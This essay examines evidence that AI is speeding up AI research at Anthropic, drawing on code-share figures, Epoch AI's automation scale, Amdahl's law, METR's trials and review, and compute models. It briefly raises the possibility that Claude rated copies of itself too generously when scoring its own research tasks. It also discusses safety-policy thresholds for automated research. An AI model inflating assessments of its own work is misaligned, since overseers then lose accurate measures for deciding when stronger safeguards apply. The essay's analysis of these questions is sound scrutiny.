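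Anthropic's figure is the share of lines of code merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. Its leaders have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because Claude wrote some of the untraced lines and other programs generated others.

The company also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of them, it wrote 640 lines and the other 160 still exceed her whole daily output in 2024. She probably isn't typing more than before, since Claude's true share is likely higher than 80% and some of the 160 lines are machine-generated too. But Claude's 640 lines could have replaced at most the 100 she used to merge, so at least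 540 of them are additional to what people had been writing.

Some of the additional work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on them, so Anthropic did not save four years of work. Other additional work may be worth very little. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

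### Rating research tasks from AL0 to AL5

Rating whole tasks avoids some of these problems. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its entry for computer researchers is too vague to be much help. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore made its own list for AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list has more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 (also written AL0 to AL5, for "automation level") for how far current systems automate it.

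| Level | Epoch AI's label | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for example for looking something up |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
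| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch's staff made these ratings, which Epoch calls "quite subjective". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) puts 26% of the company's research and development at the fourth level, where Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model may rate work done by another copy of itself too generously. This would matter less for the rise since February if the raters applied the same standard in both months.

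The rise also looks more sudden than the underlying change may have been, because a count of tasks above a threshold can rise steeply while each task changes only a little. Suppose Claude does 100 equally large tasks at AL3, and a better model moves 26 of them to AL4. The share that Claude leads rises from zero to 26%, although the average level rises only from 3 to 3.26. The difference between the two levels is still important, because at AL4 the person no longer makes the decisions along the way and has handed over most of the method as well as the execution.

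A compiler would get the highest rating on this scale, AL5, because it translates a program into machine code from beginning to end with nobody involved, yet it is still an instrument by nearly every criterion. The scale measures how much of a task people have handed over, but not how many decisions the task contained, so an index of this kind depends heavily on the list of tasks. If the list has ten tasks for writing the code and only one for choosing the research question, automating the coding will look like automating most of the research.

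Epoch points out that the list may go out of date. People write a memo on the main findings when they finish an experiment, but AI systems might share results some other way. AI research could also come to be done in ways that look nothing like the human work on the list.

### From a share of the work to a speedup

Amdahl's law converts a share of the work into a speedup by dividing the old total time by the new one. If coding takes 40% of research time and AI reduces the time for 80% of that coding to zero, it removes 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the total, and the project goes 1/0.68 = 1.47 times as fast. If AI removed 26% of all working time, the project would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. These speedups are upper limits for those shares of the work, because they assume that the work AI takes over takes no time at all. To double the speed, AI would have to remove half of all working time.

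The calculation leaves out any help that AI gives with the other tasks. If 26% of the work took no time and AI also helped people do the remaining 74% one and a half times as fast, the work as a whole would go 2.03 times as fast. So Claude could lead only about a quarter of the work while the whole goes twice as fast. Almost half of the time saved would then come from help at levels such as AL2 and AL3, which the headline figure does not count.

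The calculation also assumes that AI's share of the tasks, or of the lines of code, equals its share of the time. But AI systems probably take over the easy parts first. If the first 80% of the lines had taken only half of the coding time, eliminating that time would save 20% of the project, for a speedup of 1.25. People also have to check the work, and if checking took a quarter of the 32% saved, the speedup would fall from 1.47 to 1.32. Anthropic has already found that human review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code.

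Finally, Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but people who get a faster tool usually take on more. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this objection in 1988 about computers with many processors, whose users tended to solve larger problems in the same time. Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours a week on coding and 24 on other work, and AI makes her coding ten times as fast. She could finish her old week's work in 25.6 hours, a speedup of 1.56. If she instead keeps her 40-hour schedule, she does work each week that would once have taken 184 hours (160 of coding and 24 of other work), a speedup of 4.6.

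Both figures are correct for the same person using the same tool. Which one is nearer to the real gain depends on whether the extra code is worth having. Her research may be moving far more than 1.56 times as fast if the code runs experiments that settle important questions, or less than that if it produces variations nobody looks at. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog similarly objected that measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores that AI changes what work a company does.

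### Brooks's argument, and a reply to it

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, applied the same arithmetic to software in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He distinguished the essential difficulties of programming, which come from working out what the software must do and how its parts fit together, from the accidental ones, which come from expressing that design in a language a machine can run. Brooks thought that high-level languages had raised productivity more than anything else, perhaps fivefold, because they removed so much accidental difficulty. But such a tool can remove the accidental part only once. Eliminating that part could not make programmers ten times as productive unless it took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade.

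Narayanan made essentially the same argument about coding agents, estimating that execution is about a third of software work, which limits the speedup to a factor of 1.5. Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself, by contrast, describes direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and considers what would happen if Claude did everything else while people spent most of their time on that fraction. If direction-setting is 5% of the work, Amdahl's law allows a speedup of up to a factor of 20, and Brooks's condition for a tenfold gain would be met.

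Much of this disagreement is about what counts as essential. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is now good at this. Brooks would probably have called some of this work essential, because deciding what a failure means for the design is part of the design. He also assumed that people would do the essential work, and compilers gave him no reason to think otherwise. A system that chooses a method takes on some of that work, so his argument no longer limits the possible speedup as firmly. It still shows that the speedup depends on how much of the work remains with people, and neither Narayanan nor Anthropic has timed that part.

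### Asking people, and timing them

The simplest way to estimate the gain is to ask the people who use the tools. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent said Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction is sensible because it is meant to exclude the extra work that inflates a count of code. Anthropic thought the true gain was probably somewhat lower but found the answer plausible.

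In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts that the employees' productivity rose fourfold. Anthropic had estimated that AI would double overall progress only if the gain to its staff were about ten times the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood thinks that if a fortyfold gain means every researcher does the same work 40 times as fast, it would far more than double progress. It guesses that a factor of about five would be enough to double it. A real factor of four would then have brought Anthropic close to doubling progress, and Redwood did not believe that this had happened.

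A simple model makes the disagreement easier to follow. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress depends on labour *L* and on the computing power *C* available for experiments, with exponents that come from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \, C^{0.45}$$

If labour becomes four times as productive and computing power stays the same, software progress goes 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast. A fortyfold gain would make it 7.6 times as fast. Overall progress would speed up by less, since it also comes from training models with more computing power. The exponents are a guess, but in any model of this kind progress speeds up by less than labour productivity does, because researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run.

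Another reason to doubt the fourfold estimate is that people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed this with a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains how the trial worked.

1. Sixteen experienced developers of open-source software listed real tasks from their own projects, most of which would take an hour or two.
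2. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI.
3. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks.
4. The developers did the work, recorded their screens and reported how long it had taken. After tasks with AI, they also estimated how much time it had saved.

Before they began, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 with it, and the developer believed afterwards that it would have taken about 150 without. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%.

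The slowdown is now out of date as a measure of AI tools. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they worked on large projects they had known for five years on average, where an assistant had the least to add. The gap between how fast they felt they worked and their measured speed is the more lasting finding, though its size may change with better tools.

In February 2026, METR reported on an attempt to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Developers who had taken part before were now about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR did not trust these figures, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. The experiment had therefore begun to leave out the people who gained most, so the true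 gain was probably larger. This makes the question hard to settle by experiment, since a fair comparison needs people who are willing to work without AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the upper end, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some releases may be larger or better, which a count would miss. But Amdahl's law predicts this pattern if deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it have not sped up nearly as much as the coding.

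This is only indirect evidence about Anthropic, whose researchers use much stronger models than the developers in the 2025 trial did, know those models very well, and do not need anyone to download their experiments. It still suggests that we should discount the company's survey results by an unknown and possibly large amount. METR (2026) reached a similar view in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

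### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far about whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. It had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees.

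The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number for each model. METR found that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

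Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR itself warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

METR estimated, again with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that the company had not simply scaled up training faster than before. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting them and seldom by contributing independently, though there were signs that this would soon change. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which help at the lower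 levels accounts for much of the gain.

In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not produce an equal gain for the company. If the factor of 12 were right, Greenblatt's exponents would imply that software progress had become nearly four times as fast, even with no more computing power for experiments.

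Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR writes that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers with a conclusion about what caused the acceleration and very little of the evidence for it.

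### Whether AI has doubled the pace

Before METR's report, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September it again found no sustained doubling due to AI. The private version of the August report was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

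Part of the apparent contradiction comes from confusing the total acceleration with the part due to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace, although METR's margin of error easily includes a doubling.

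The estimates also cover different models. The system card, or technical report, for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. This probably also explains why people who look only at public results see less of a change. In his September essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. They make the argument much harder, but outsiders know least about them, and three models over a few months are a small sample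 for estimating a trend.

METR's result also does not show that Anthropic's staff were right in March about the factor of four. The study covers October, after several more generations of models. It also compares Anthropic with its recent past, when its researchers already had some help from AI, whereas the staff polled had to imagine having none.

The index consists of tasks whose answers can be checked with a program or a rubric, and agents do their best research where they have a clear score to raise. If AI helps researchers most with whatever they can score, the index will rise faster than the models' general ability. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration for this reason. It also gives reasons why its estimate may be too low, including evidence that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

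The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a large acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Anthropic has reasons to report either a higher or a lower figure. Fast progress appeals to investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, but admitting that it had crossed the threshold would bring new obligations. An outside estimate is therefore useful, even if it is heavily redacted.

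### What else could have caused the acceleration

Tadepalli disputes the 80% that METR attributes to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also need computing power to try out ideas. If AI helps them produce ideas and code faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test those ideas without delay. Part of the acceleration then comes from the extra computing power.

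Suppose labour becomes twice as productive and the company doubles its computing power for experiments. In the model, software progress doubles, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. The increase in labour productivity alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, and the increase in computing power alone 1.37 times. To double progress without more computing power, AI would have to make labour about 3.5 times as productive. Tadepalli concludes that less than half of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI, and that this result does not depend on these exponents.

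This either corrects METR or only divides the credit differently, depending on what we want to know. If the company bought the computers because AI had made its researchers faster, it would have had neither gain without AI, and the larger share METR credits to AI seems fair. If we ask what would slow progress down, Tadepalli's division is more useful because it implies, as he concludes himself, that limiting computing power for research would have a large effect even if the AI systems stayed the same. The distinction also matters for predictions, since a company can give every researcher a better model at once but has to buy, house and power additional chips.

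METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, since its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extends the trend in Anthropic's index to estimate that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

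Such an extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first 26%. If Anthropic gave Claude the easiest tasks first, the index will rise more slowly as it gets higher, and the remaining tasks will limit overall speed. McCandlish notes that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. But the models are also improving, and many of the tasks Claude was leading by August had looked hard to hand over in February.
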